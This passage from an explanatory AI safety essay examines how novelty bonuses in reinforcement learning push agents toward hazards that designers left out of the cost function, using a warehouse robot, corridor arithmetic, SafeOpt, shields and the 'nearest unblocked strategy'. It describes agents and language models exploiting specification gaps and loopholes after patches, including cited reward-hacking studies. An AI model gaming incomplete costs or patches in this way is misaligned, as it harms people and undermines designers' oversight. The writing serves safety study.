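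A newly installed robot is another exception. On its first day, the aisles are as novel to it as everywhere else, even though the designers covered them best. If n is 1 everywhere, the factor exp(βn) is the same for every outing and cancels when divided by Z(β), so the expected gap stays at 0.20 however large β is. Novelty and missing costs overlap only once the robot is familiar with the places that the cost function covers. Designers usually write costs for the places where they expect a robot to work, and the robot usually works in those places first, so the argument typically applies to an established robot at its original site.

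The two kinds of coverage can also differ because of how a company develops its product. A robot may have trained in fifty warehouses with a cost function that engineers wrote for only one of them. Battery stores could then be familiar from training but missing from the cost function. The novelty bonus would not draw the robot towards them, but the robot would still drive through them whenever they lay on a convenient route.

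### When the overlap is strongest

Novelty and missing costs overlap most when the same data trains both the cost model and the novelty detector. Suppose the warehouse uses the learned cost function described earlier, and engineers train the predictor for random network distillation on the same labelled video. The bonus will then tend to be high on images for which the cost network has no labels to go by, so it rewards the agent for entering situations where no one has checked the cost.

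How long novelty and missing costs coincide depends on how the engineers use the new footage. If they freeze both the predictor and the cost network, the bonus stays high wherever the footage differs from the labelled data, for as long as the robot runs. In the ordinary version of the method, the predictor keeps learning from everything the robot sees, but nobody labels most of it. After a hundred visits to the battery store, the predictor's error there has fallen, but the cost network's estimate is no better than before. The bonus no longer attracts the robot to the store, but it also no longer indicates that the cost estimate is unreliable.

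In a third arrangement, people label the new footage as it arrives. The cost gap then shrinks along with the novelty, and exploration becomes a way of finding omissions. In the Price equation, the robot's extra visits raise the average gap by 0.60, while adding the missing penalty of 10 lowers it by 0.80, which leaves no gap. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the visits do before anyone labels the footage, and on whether the camera shows the damage. In the battery store it may not, because the cells are under the floor.

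Even when the cost network and the novelty predictor share data, the cost network may be right about an unfamiliar place, for example if it outputs zero for an empty room. The two also generalise differently, so one may treat a new image as ordinary while the other does not. Whether prediction error flags a learned evaluator's mistakes is an empirical question.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states a version of the overlap explicitly. The paper concerns rewards, and defines the reward gap Δ(s,a) as the reward the agent receives minus the reward its designers truly intended. It then assumes that

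E[|Δ(s,a)|] ≤ f(σₘ(s,a), σₕ(s,a))

where σₘ measures how far several of the agent's value estimates disagree, σₕ measures how far human annotators disagree, and f increases with both. Singha points out that researchers have mostly used the first kind of uncertainty to guide agents towards uncertain regions, and worries that optimisation goes furthest wrong in just those regions.

The assumption is plausible, but it only sets an upper bound on the gap. It implies that the gap is small where uncertainty is low, but allows it to be zero where uncertainty is high, as in the empty rooms. The case against novelty bonuses also requires that gaps tend to be larger where uncertainty is higher. The bound itself can fail. If the robot crosses the store a hundred times and nothing in its reward or cost changes, its value estimates will come to agree closely, while the gap remains 10. Using disagreement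 among annotators to measure uncertainty would not help if they all watched the same video and none of them knew about the cells.

### Designers think about rare disasters

Cost functions fitted to data are most accurate in ordinary situations, because those situations supply most of the data. This is less clearly true of cost functions that people write. Safety engineers often start from the worst accidents they can imagine, such as a fire or a worker caught in a machine, which a working robot may never experience. The marked zones around the loading machinery are the best example in the warehouse. The robot has hardly ever been inside them, so they carry a high novelty bonus, but they also have the most carefully considered entry in the cost function.

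So the covariance depends on which rare situations the designers considered. Designers tend to think of past accidents and the hazards their profession has learned to look for. A good engineer would probably list a fire in the battery store, but might well miss cracks in hidden cells caused by the weight of a robot that never hits anything. A hand-written cost function can therefore be accurate for famous disasters and daily routine but poor for situations that are rare and unremarkable. Novelty bonuses reward visits to all rare situations alike, including those the cost function covers well.

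This objection narrows the argument more than it defeats it. The covariance is positive only if the average gap is larger over novel outings than over familiar ones. A team that anticipates nine out of ten rare hazards still misses one. If the same team has watched the robot work in the aisles for months, it has probably found nearly everything that goes wrong there.

### Bonuses fade, but discoveries last

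A count-based bonus falls as 1/√N, so the attraction of the battery store is temporary. With β at 2, the store's novelty at 1 and the aisles' novelty at 0.1, the bonus multiplies the odds of choosing the store over the aisles by exp(1.8), or about 6. When N reaches 4, the factor is about 2.2. When N reaches 100, the store and the aisles are equally novel, and the bonus no longer affects the choice.

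Caron and colleagues regard this decline as a requirement for a good bonus. A bonus that persists changes the problem the agent is solving and can leave it with a policy that is not the best for the original task. If the bonus fades, the agent's objective gradually returns to ordinary reward and specified cost. A cautious designer might conclude that any risk from the bonus is limited to training and will be over before the robot enters service.

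The attraction does fade, but some of its effects can outlast it. The most obvious is the harm done before it fades. A hundred visits at 10 units each do 1,000 units of damage, and if one cracked cell can start a fire, a single visit may be too many. As the bonus for one place fades, the agent also moves on to others. If a building has a thousand unlisted rooms and one in five hides something like the battery store, a robot that visits every room just once still does 2,000 units of uncounted damage.

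The agent also keeps what it has learned. Suppose the store lies on the shortcut described earlier. A robot rewarded only for deliveries might never have tried the door. With the bonus, the robot goes through a few times and learns that the route is quicker. From then on, the ordinary reward is enough to keep it using the shortcut, even if the bonus has fallen to zero. The exploration has permanently changed p₀, which the formula takes as given. When a blind spot also increases the ordinary reward, this change is probably more serious than the temporary attraction, because the damage continues for as long as the robot is in service.

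### Noise without information

As the broken display showed, a bonus can be high where there is nothing to discover. Caron and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, using the standard terms. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance that more data would remove, such as not knowing whether a floor is slippery. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes themselves, which more data would not remove. The argument about missing costs holds only if the bonus tracks epistemic uncertainty, because only epistemic uncertainty is connected to places nobody has examined.

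Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, work out how far several bonuses depart from this. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts up, the agent must choose between two permanent modes:

- In *inspection* mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. Its display then stays off.
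- In *play* mode, the machine never answers that question. Its display stays active and responds to the agent's button presses with a digit that the agent controls and a colour that a fair coin decides.

In both modes the agent can hear the alarm if it rings. It knows the rule behind the display from the beginning, so watching the display teaches it nothing. An agent that has inspected can simulate the display by flipping a coin, but one that has played can't reconstruct the answer it skipped, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. Viteri and colleagues prove that inspection is therefore strictly more informative, in the sense that an inspecting agent's history can be used to reproduce what any other policy would have seen, to any desired accuracy, while the reverse is false.

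Count-based bonuses nevertheless favour play. In inspection mode nearly every observation is the same blank, so the bonus for another blank keeps shrinking. In play mode the observations are spread over four possible labels, so each label's count grows more slowly. For example, the bonus for the next observation is about 0.10 after a hundred identical observations, but about 0.20 after a hundred spread evenly over the four labels. Viteri and colleagues prove that in any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total count bonus skips the inspection.

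A bonus for surprise has the same result for a slightly different reason. The first observation carries two bits of surprise on average in both modes. After that, the coloured coin adds one bit at every tick of an active display, forever, while a display that is off adds none. Every optimal policy therefore skips the inspection, for any discount factor below 1. Rewarding the agent for empowerment also fails, because only an active display gives it something to control.

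Information gain does better here. If the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that the alarm will ring and that it won't, inspection immediately yields one bit about the alarm. In play mode, the agent can learn about the alarm only by waiting. Discounting makes early information worth more, so every optimal policy inspects. Without discounting, however, both modes yield the same two bits in total over an unlimited run, so the objective ranks them equally. Two other measures of belief change also favor inspection here, but in a separate example they wrongly rank learning three facts one after another above learning the same three and a fourth all at once.

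These results describe the best possible policy for each bonus in environments that Viteri and colleagues designed for the purpose. They don't establish what a neural network would learn in practice, but they do rule out defending the argument by saying that a clever enough agent would recognise the noise and ignore it. The optimal agent in these examples understands the display perfectly and still chooses it because doing so earns the bonus.

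This only appears to conflict with a result by Bellemare and others, cited by Caron and colleagues, that count bonuses can be read as a form of information gain. The information in that result concerns a statistical model of how often each observation occurs. In the alarm example, this model tallies the four labels without using the known rule for the display. An agent can keep refining these tallies without learning anything about the alarm. A count bonus therefore measures ignorance relative to one particular model, which may have nothing to do with harm.

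In the warehouse, the flickering display weakens the link between novelty and missing costs, and makes the robot safer by wasting its time. If the designers replace prediction error with information gain, the display's novelty drops to about that of the aisles, because the robot can't learn to predict the next flicker. At β = 2, the expected gap then rises from 0.51 back to 0.80, so the better exploration method removes an accidental safeguard.

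Random outcomes can also be harmful. Suppose the robot can bump an unstable stack of parcels without registering a collision, and the parcels fall a different way each time. A bonus for prediction error would keep rewarding the robot for every fall, even after long experience. If the cost function doesn't penalize fallen parcels, nothing would offset that bonus. A bonus for information gain would fade after a few falls.

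### What offsets the bonus

Where the specified cost is zero, no penalty counts against the novelty bonus, but a visit to the battery store still takes time that the robot could spend on deliveries. Suppose a delivery earns 1 and takes a minute, and a detour into the store takes 40 seconds. The robot then gives up two thirds of a delivery's reward by making the detour, so it goes only if βn exceeds 0.67. With β at 0.5, it never goes. With β at 2 and a count bonus, it goes eight times, doing at least 80 units of damage, before the bonus for a ninth visit only equals the lost reward. A small bonus can thus be harmless even when the missing cost is large, provided that the detour takes enough time away from deliveries. Where the store lies on the shortcut, the reward already favors going through it, and the bonus strengthens that preference.

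A learned cost function may supply an offset by accident if it overestimates the cost of the store. A physical obstacle, such as a locked door, works whatever the cost function contains. A shield may not help, because its builders may have relied on the same list of hazards as the people who wrote the costs.

In the marked zones, by contrast, the designers' penalty deters visits. A five-second visit has a specified cost of 5, so if the multiplier λ is 1, a bonus of 2 is not nearly enough to justify it. But the penalty also shifts some exploration to the battery store, which raises the expected gap. This effect appears when the marked zones are added to the earlier table, without the display, with a share of 0.02 taken from the aisles and a novelty of 1. Without the penalty, the expected gap at β = 2 would be 0.75. With it, the robot almost never enters the marked zones, and the expected gap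 is 0.81.

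## Exploration at the edge of a constraint

A penalty on the marked zones keeps the warehouse robot out of them but not away from their edges. The half-metre strip beside the loading machine carries no penalty, even though the machine's arm sweeps across it. A robot that only makes deliveries might pass through the strip now and then. A novelty bonus is likely to bring it there more often, partly because the robot gains from using its full cost budget and partly because it finds less and less that is new on the rest of the permitted floor. Even a small error in where the zone's boundary is drawn does harm there.

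### Spending the budget

The robot maximises its return J(π) while keeping its average specified cost C(π) within the budget d. If a policy leaves some of the budget unspent, and a second policy exceeds the budget but has a higher return, the robot can do better by following the second policy on a small share of its shifts and the first on the rest. With a small enough share, the average cost stays within the budget and the average return rises. The best feasible policy therefore spends the whole budget whenever some policy that exceeds it has a higher return. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) uses a theorem of Altman's that turns any such mixture into an ordinary policy that takes each action in each state exactly as often as the mixture does.

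So either the best policy spends the whole budget, or no policy at all has a higher return and the limit makes no difference. Mathematicians call this *complementary slackness*:

λ(C(π*) − d) = 0

Here π* is the best feasible policy, and the multiplier λ is the rate at which extra budget would raise the return. If π* leaves some of the budget unused, more would not raise the return and λ is zero, so λ can be positive only when π* uses the whole budget.

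A novelty bonus can push a robot up to a cost limit that previously had no effect on its behavior. Suppose a robot rewarded only for deliveries has an average collision cost of 2 per shift and a limit of 5. It has no reason to use the other 3 units, because there are no parcels in the marked zones. A large enough bonus makes time in those unfamiliar zones rewarding, so the robot uses the 3 units on three seconds there per shift. The average cost rises from 2 to 5 without breaching the limit, even though the designers may have chosen 5 as a generous ceiling that they never expected the robot to reach.

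Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, study the extreme case, an agent whose only objective is to explore. The agent maximises the entropy of its visits to states and actions, subject to a limit on cost. Entropy is highest when the visits are spread evenly. In one task, the agent had to swing up a pole hinged to a cart while keeping the cart near the middle of its rail. Swinging the pole up gave the agent many more states to visit, but it required the cart to move. As entropy rose during training, the cost moved towards the limit, and the later policies used the space close to the edge to swing the pole up faster. The results did not match theory exactly, because the final policies in the runs with the heaviest penalty weight stayed somewhat below the cost limit.

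Training algorithms can also overshoot the limit. Wolf and colleagues compared their method, which adds a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit, with one that adjusts a multiplier during training. In a small grid with four holes to avoid, they checked the policies repeatedly over the last 1,000 rounds of training. The multiplier method's policies were no more than 0.01 above the limit in only 51 per cent of the checks, against 92 per cent for the penalty method. An agent that hovers around its limit can therefore exceed it for much of its training.

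None of this is a fault if the costs are right, because the budget is meant to be used. But the robot gets the most from its budget where the bonus is large relative to the *specified* cost, so it will seek out places where the designers set the cost too low. Suppose two marked zones are equally unfamiliar and each second in either does 1 unit of real harm, but the specified cost is 1 per second in the first zone and 0.5 in the second. The 3 spare units allow three seconds in the first zone or six in the second. The robot will choose the second zone until its novelty wears off, doing 6 units of harm while the logs show 3.

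### Novelty runs out in the interior

The budget explains why an exploring agent crosses the line. The agent's visits may also cluster just inside the line, as a corridor of ten cells shows. The agent starts each episode in cell 1, walks as far as it chooses and stops. The ordinary reward is in cell 7. Real harm begins at cell 8, but the designers drew the line one cell too late, so the specified cost begins at cell 9. Of the first hundred episodes, 96 ended in cell 7 and four in cell 10.

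| Cells | True cost per visit | Specified cost per visit | Visits so far | Bonus (1/√N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

Without a bonus, the agent has no reason to go beyond cell 7, and it does no harm. With β at 1, it collects a total bonus of 0.7 if it stops at cell 7, 1.2 at cell 8 and 1.7 at cell 9. The specification assigns no cost to cell 8, so the agent always goes at least that far. With a budget of 0.1 per episode, it can also enter cell 9 in one episode in ten. Continuing to cell 10 would double both the extra bonus and the extra cost, so the agent would gain no more bonus per unit of budget. Each further unit of budget would allow one more visit to cell 9, which adds 0.5 to the bonus, so λ is 0.5.

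The agent now incurs an average specified cost of 0.1 per episode, exactly its budget. The true cost averages 1.1, of which 0.1 comes from the visits to cell 9 that the designers allowed and 1 comes from cell 8, which the agent enters in every episode. Cell 8 is the only cell with a cost gap and is among the least familiar, so the covariance between novelty and cost gap is positive.

The bonus in cell 8 fades as the agent keeps returning, and the cell reaches its hundredth visit after 96 more episodes. Over the same period, the budget allows only about ten visits to cell 9, where the bonus is still about 0.27. The constraint keeps the area behind it novel by limiting visits. For a robot with a camera, the edge may also stay interesting for longer, because from there the robot can see places it rarely or never enters.

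This depends on the permitted area being small enough for the agent to get used to it. A robot with a thousand unvisited, permitted rooms can collect large bonuses for a long time without going near a boundary. The corridor also exaggerates the contrast because the agent has to pass through every nearer cell to reach a farther one, so visits can never increase with distance. A bonus based on prediction error may be nearly the same for cells 7 and 8 if they look alike.

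When a state has many dimensions, most of the permitted region is near an edge. Suppose each measurement has its own upper and lower limit, and a state counts as near the edge if the distance from any measurement to one of its limits is at most 5 per cent of that measurement's permitted range. With one measurement, a tenth of the permitted region is near the edge. With 26, as in Houthooft and colleagues' walking robot, the share is 1 − 0.9²⁶, or about 94 per cent. An agent that spread its visits evenly over such a region would nearly always be close to a limit.

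### Where a misplaced line matters

Moving the line in the corridor from cell 8 to cell 9 changes only the specified cost of cell 8. An agent that stays in cells 1 to 7 does no harm either way. In general, the damage from a small boundary error is the number of visits to the strip between the specified and true boundaries, multiplied by the harm per visit. An imprecise line therefore does little damage if the agent seldom goes near it, and tests with such an agent won't reveal the error.

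Errors in the other direction do no harm beyond the lost access. If the specified cost had begun at cell 7, it would have applied to visits that do no damage. But the two kinds of error don't cancel out. Suppose the designers are equally likely to draw the line one cell too early, in the right place or one cell too late. An agent that always goes to the last cell without a specified cost will do harm in one of the three cases, whereas an agent that stops at cell 5 will do none in any of them.

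Designers who know that the penalty's boundary may be wrong by a cell can add a margin by starting the penalty a cell early, though this also keeps the agent out of some harmless places. This works for errors up to the size of the margin. If they discover the damage only afterwards, they can still move the boundary, but the agent may then concentrate its visits along the new one. A margin doesn't help with the battery store, which isn't next to any boundary.

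### Lava and ice

Some experimental evidence suggests that agents seeking the unfamiliar run into more hazards. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) built a grid world with walls, ice and lava. Lava kills the agent and ends the episode. On ice, the agent can't control where it ends up. The agent starts in a corner room whose exit is a bottleneck formed by walls and lava. Past the exit, it can reach a larger area by a shortcut over the ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

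Mantiuk and colleagues gave the agents a bonus for exploring instead of any external reward, and varied the type of bonus. The novelty bonus was −log of the share of the agent's visits that had gone to a state, so it was 2.3 for a state with 10 per cent of the visits and 4.6 for one with 1 per cent. The other bonuses were information gain, empowerment (which is highest where different actions lead reliably to different outcomes) and two combinations of them, a sum and a product.

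Two kinds of agent received these bonuses. The tabular agent kept a separate record for each position and direction, and ran for five rounds of 10,000 steps. The other used Dreamer, a system that learns a compressed model of the world from images, and ran for a million steps.

| Bonus | Tabular agent | Dreamer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Explored less thoroughly than with information gain | Explored less thoroughly than with information gain |
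| Information gain | Discovered the most states, but often died | Left the first room |
| Empowerment | Stayed at the start and never died | Explored the first room, but never got past the bottleneck |
| Information gain plus empowerment | Explored most of the grid, with more discoveries per death | Similar benefit, but weaker |

The information-gain agent's death is relevant to behaviour at edges because the agent went onto the ice to learn to predict it, lost control and slid into the lava. Information gain should fade where outcomes are purely random, but Mantiuk and colleagues found that in practice it often failed to distinguish randomness from ignorance. Adding empowerment made the agent avoid the ice once it recognised that it had no control there. According to their conference poster, the combination explores better than empowerment alone and more safely than information gain alone.

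The Dreamer agent with the novelty bonus failed in a different way, seeing and doing less than agents with the other bonuses in a further set of small worlds. Its learned representation of the world constantly shifted slightly, so it could collect the bonus without going anywhere new. Like the broken display in the warehouse, these shifts would waste an agent's time and so keep it out of trouble.

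These results are better evidence about hazards in general than about misdrawn boundaries. Falling into lava ended the episode, and with it the chance to collect more of the bonus, but it carried no explicit penalty for the agent to weigh against that bonus. In effect, all of the lava was unpenalised, so the designers had no boundary to misplace. To test the claim about edges, an experimenter would have to penalise the lava, start the penalty one cell too late, and compare how often agents with and without a bonus enter the unpenalised cell.

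### Sampling near the edge on purpose

Exploring at the edge of a constraint is not always a mistake. In safe Bayesian optimisation, researchers look for the best setting of some device, such as the controller of a drone, without ever trying a dangerous one. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard algorithm, SafeOpt. Each setting x has an unknown value f(x), which the algorithm can measure with some noise. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least h, a threshold the user chooses. The user must also supply at least one setting known to be safe and a number L that limits how fast f can change between settings.

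The algorithm then repeats four steps.

1. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings have similar values. For every setting x, this gives a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) that very probably contain f(x) between them.
2. It certifies a new setting x′ as safe if some certified setting x satisfies l(x) − L·distance(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Among the certified settings, it picks out those that might have the highest value, and the *expanders*, whose measurement might allow it to certify further settings.
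4. It tries whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds.

In the corridor, let f be a measured safety margin of 7.5 minus the cell number, with h at 0 and L at 1 per cell. The margin is 0.5 in cell 7 and −0.5 in cell 8. Suppose measurements in cell 5 give a lower bound of 2.2. The algorithm can then certify cell 6, because 2.2 − 1 is positive, and cell 7, because 2.2 − 2 is positive, but not cell 8. Measuring in cell 7 won't change this as long as the bounds hold, because the lower bound there can't exceed 0.5, and subtracting 1 leaves a negative number. SafeOpt therefore also explores up to the edge, but stops one cell before the agent with the novelty bonus did.

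Sui and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. In tests on 100 random functions, with 100 starting points for each, SafeOpt very rarely sampled a value below the threshold, while a standard optimiser without the safety rule did so repeatedly. A third algorithm chose the most promising of the certified settings without trying to expand the certified set. It was also safe, but it sometimes got stuck and missed better settings beyond the edge because it never tested the mediocre ones near it.

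Later work also describes exploration concentrating near the boundary of the safe set. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) notes that the most uncertain settings usually lie on this boundary, which makes exploration efficient. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which applies the idea to communication networks, places the expanders near the boundary. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the algorithm's exploration component keeps sampling near the boundary until the safe set can't grow any further. It then reduces the remaining uncertainty there to very low values before moving to the interior.

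SafeOpt's guarantee rests on the strong assumption that a setting is safe whenever f, the quantity being measured, is above the threshold. If some harm doesn't affect f, the algorithm will certify harmful settings with full confidence. In one application, Sui and colleagues used data on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats, where bad electrode configurations are often painful. The algorithm measured muscle activity, not pain, and counted a configuration as safe if the response was strong enough. A configuration that produced a strong response and also hurt the animal would have counted as safe.

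*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the method to agents that move around. It adds the condition that the agent must be able to reach a state safely and get back again, but it still assumes that safety is a measured feature that has to stay above a threshold. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the warehouse robot. Its agent first explores for a bonus that is high where its model of the environment is uncertain, using only policies that would stay within the cost budget under every plausible model. It expands this set of safe policies by reducing uncertainty about those at the edge. In two simple control tasks, the agent incurred no cost during learning, whereas a version without this restriction on policies did. Huang and colleagues' agent similarly chooses the most uncertain policy that it can show to be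 within the limit, beginning with one already known to be safe.

In both designs, the agent is given the cost function and has to learn how the environment behaves. In the corridor, either agent would assign cell 8 zero cost from the beginning. It would explore the cell for its novelty, stay within the specified budget with high probability, and cause one unit of harm on each visit.

### Shields that share the omission

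A designer who worries about exploration at the edge of a constraint might add a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that computes one. The user specifies a safety property, such as "never enter lava", and chooses a risk threshold. For each action in each state, the software calculates the probability of eventually violating the property if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks every action whose risk is above the threshold. If all of them are, it permits only the least risky.

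The main example is a slippery grid beside lava, where the agent has a 10 per cent chance of sliding off course. With the threshold at 0.01 or 0.001, the shield kept the agent a minimum distance from the lava, and few accidents occurred. An agent without a shield learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training, even though the penalty for each fall was as large as the reward for reaching the goal. So a shield can deal with the danger of losing control near a constraint's edge, provided the edge is in the right place.

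In the corridor, a shield built from the designers' cost function would forbid cells 9 and 10. If the agent moves reliably, the shield ends its occasional visits to cell 9 and reduces the true cost from 1.1 to 1 per episode. The agent then stops at cell 8 every time, with a specified cost of zero. The remaining true cost persists because the shield enforces the designers' boundary, which is in the wrong place.

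The result is better if the floor is slippery. Suppose one step in ten carries the agent one cell further than intended. Stepping into cell 8 then has a 10 per cent risk of ending in cell 9, so a shield with a threshold of 0.01 forbids that step. It still permits the step into cell 7, because an agent that slides into cell 8 can turn back. The agent ends up in cell 8 in only about one episode in eleven, and the true cost falls to about 0.09. The shield has moved the effective boundary back by one cell, which happens to be the size of the designers' error. But this margin depends on how slippery the floor is and on the threshold, not on where the harm begins. If real harm began at cell 7, the agent would still do at least one unit of harm whenever it went as far as the shield allowed.

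The way engineers build shields can make an omission harder to notice. To keep the calculation manageable, Pranger and Könighofer's method uses a simplified model that retains only the features relevant to the safety property. If the property covers only the marked zones, the model needs the robot's position but not the reach of the machine's arm or the strength of the floor. The simplification discards those details even if the simulator represents them correctly. A shield also works independently of the learning algorithm, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out. This is normally an advantage, but it also means that a novelty bonus makes the agent test the edges of the permitted set of actions more often without changing the set itself.

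*Safety through Permissibility* (2024) presents a shielding method that generalises from the unsafe actions its users specify and blocks similar ones as well. Such a method might extend the ban on cell 9 to cell 8 if the two are alike in the relevant respects. It would be less likely to cover the battery store, which resembles nothing on the users' list. The paper acknowledges that people still have to supply the basic safety information.

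A shield adds the most protection when its specification comes from a different source than the cost function. Suppose one team writes the cost function, another writes the shield's specification, and each has a one in ten chance of overlooking a given hazard. If they work independently, the chance that both overlook it is one in a hundred. If the second team copies the first team's list of hazards, the chance stays at one in ten, however rigorously the shield enforces that list.

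## Patching costs and the nearest unblocked strategy

Eventually somebody lifts a floor panel in the battery store and finds the cracked cells. The designers respond with a *patch*, meaning a penalty or prohibition that they add after seeing or foreseeing an unwanted behaviour. The robot has been driving down the middle of the room, so they put a penalty on the middle of the room. Its routes to the loading bay then compare as follows:

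| Route | Time | Cracks cells? | Specified cost after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the store | 58 seconds | Yes | 10 |
| Along the side wall of the store | 58.5 seconds | Yes | 0 |
| Around the back of the store | 59 seconds | Yes | 0 |
| Main aisle | 60 seconds | No | 0 |

The robot moves to the side wall, where it still cracks cells and saves a second and a half over the aisle. A second patch sends it to the back of the room, and only a third returns it to the aisle. The side wall is the *nearest unblocked strategy*, the option most like the prohibited one among those the prohibition does not cover.

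The designers could have reinforced the floor instead. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), designers generally have to revise the reward when an agent exploits a flaw in it, and usually have to change the environment when an agent exploits a gap there, although the two cases overlap. A stronger floor protects the cells whichever way the robot drives, whereas a penalty protects them only from the routes it describes. However, many hazards can't be fixed by a comparable change to the environment.

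### Optimum, penalty, new optimum

The term comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the explanatory website Arbital. He imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files and tells jokes. With more computing power it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of 100 for that, and the AI turns to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the prohibited list, it plans research into a new one. After broader prohibitions, it considers paying people to administer the heroin, and then advertising to persuade people to take it voluntarily. One more patch seems to solve the problem, and the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

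Every round of the story has the same structure. Let Uᵢ be the AI's objective in round i.

1. The AI finds the best option it can attain, Xᵢ, and the programmers see that it is undesirable.
2. They devise a penalty Pᵢ to exclude it, so the objective becomes Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ.
3. The AI settles on a new optimum that looks acceptable.
4. Its range of options grows. The best option is now Xᵢ₊₁, which resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to avoid Pᵢ.

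The third step makes the cycle hard to notice, because any test the programmers run then will show that the patch worked. In Yudkowsky's story, the range of options grows because the AI becomes more intelligent. A novelty bonus can have a similar effect without any upgrade, since an exploring agent keeps finding options it did not know it had.

A little algebra explains why the replacement tends to be close by. Suppose that moving a distance z away from X lowers the agent's objective by at most Kz, and that a patch covers everything within a distance ρ of X. An option just outside the patch is then worth at least about U(X) − Kρ. If H is the behaviour the designers want, the patch must fail whenever

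Kρ < U(X) − U(H)

because something just outside it still beats H. In the warehouse, the middle of the store is two seconds faster than the aisle. If each metre of detour adds at most a quarter of a second, a penalty that reaches less than eight metres to either side can't succeed, as long as there is floor beyond it to drive on. The battery store is smaller than that, which is why three patches were enough.

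Yudkowsky names three preconditions. The agent must be choosing actions for their consequences, or running some other search in which whatever recommended a blocked strategy will also recommend similar ones. The domain must be *rich*, so that nobody can be certain of having described every relevant alternative to the blocked strategy. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square plays the same strategic role, but a chemist who forbids heroin cannot check every molecule. Finally, the designers must lack an exact specification of what they value. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but a chess program has an exact definition of checkmate, so its programmers don't need an endless series of patches.

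The warehouse robot clearly meets the first and third conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on the hazard. A single room has only a few routes, while a large building with changing stock has more combinations of place, load and speed than anyone could list.

Yudkowsky also notes that when a law bans a profitable practice, people very often switch to a similar one that barely complies, although he concedes that law-abiding people are a poor analogy for algorithms. His deeper argument is that people underestimate how much a simple phrase contains. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of non-poisonous molecules has an extremely complicated shape. Similarly, "do this, but not in some weird harmful way" sounds like a short instruction only to a listener who already has a full concept of harm, and an agent with that concept would need just one patch.

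### Christiano's reply

In the comments on the page, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agrees with most of the reasoning but draws a different lesson. He thinks it unlikely that people will build systems that maximise something and rule out the bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, since the approach "looks totally doomed". He argues that if designers want something they can't define explicitly, they need a system that does not maximise an explicit definition. He therefore treats the problem as a reductio of the whole design. Any system that has it will probably fail for many other reasons too, so fixing this problem alone would achieve little.

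Yudkowsky replied that the real disagreement might be over whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space. He expected Christiano to say no and to cite agents that act on what an overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky thought such agents would probably turn out to maximise something too, once somebody worked out the architecture in detail.

Christiano's reply has proved a poor forecast of ordinary practice. The constrained Markov decision process, still the standard framework for safe reinforcement learning, has exactly the form he considered doomed. Language model developers also patch. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes their routine as discovering a behaviour, patching the reward model and repeating, and observes that each fix tends to be followed by new forms of gaming along dimensions that nobody was monitoring. But Christiano was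 mainly discussing how to build aligned systems, and his point still holds as advice on that. It does not help the owners of the warehouse robot, who would have had to build a different one to follow it.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested a way to make each patch cover more cases. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they keep adding colours to the ban. Armstrong proposes treating these prohibitions as examples from which the robot would infer the general rule that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first patch requires some learning of this sort, because it has to apply in every room and under all kinds of lighting.

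Several rules usually fit the same examples. The three patches in the battery store are consistent with "keep out of the battery store", "keep off thin floor panels" and "don't damage equipment, even if you can't see it", and all three rules keep the robot in the aisle. But where a cable duct runs under thin panels in the loading bay, the first rule lets the robot drive over it and the other two don't. One patch from the loading bay would settle this, but more patches from the battery store wouldn't. On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky makes the related objection that examples labelled by people are unlikely to cover every dimension of what those people care about. Armstrong leaves open whether an agent could learn deep enough rules, and whether it might learn to manipulate the people who supply the patches.

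Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, found that patches in plain language did not stop a model from finding further loopholes. Current language models can apply a prohibition in ordinary words to new cases, but in that study this ability was not enough. The finding counts against a common objection that the vase example is unfair because a child scolded for breaking a white vase does not conclude that she may break blue ones, and an engineer would know better than to write such a narrow rule.

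The study used 72 simulated settings, each with a written regulation and a method for scoring outcomes. A language model proposed strategies, a second model worked out their consequences, and reinforcement learning rewarded higher-scoring proposals. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever it exploited one, the system wrote a patch in ordinary language and added it to the model's instructions. Any later proposal that violated a patch received no reward.

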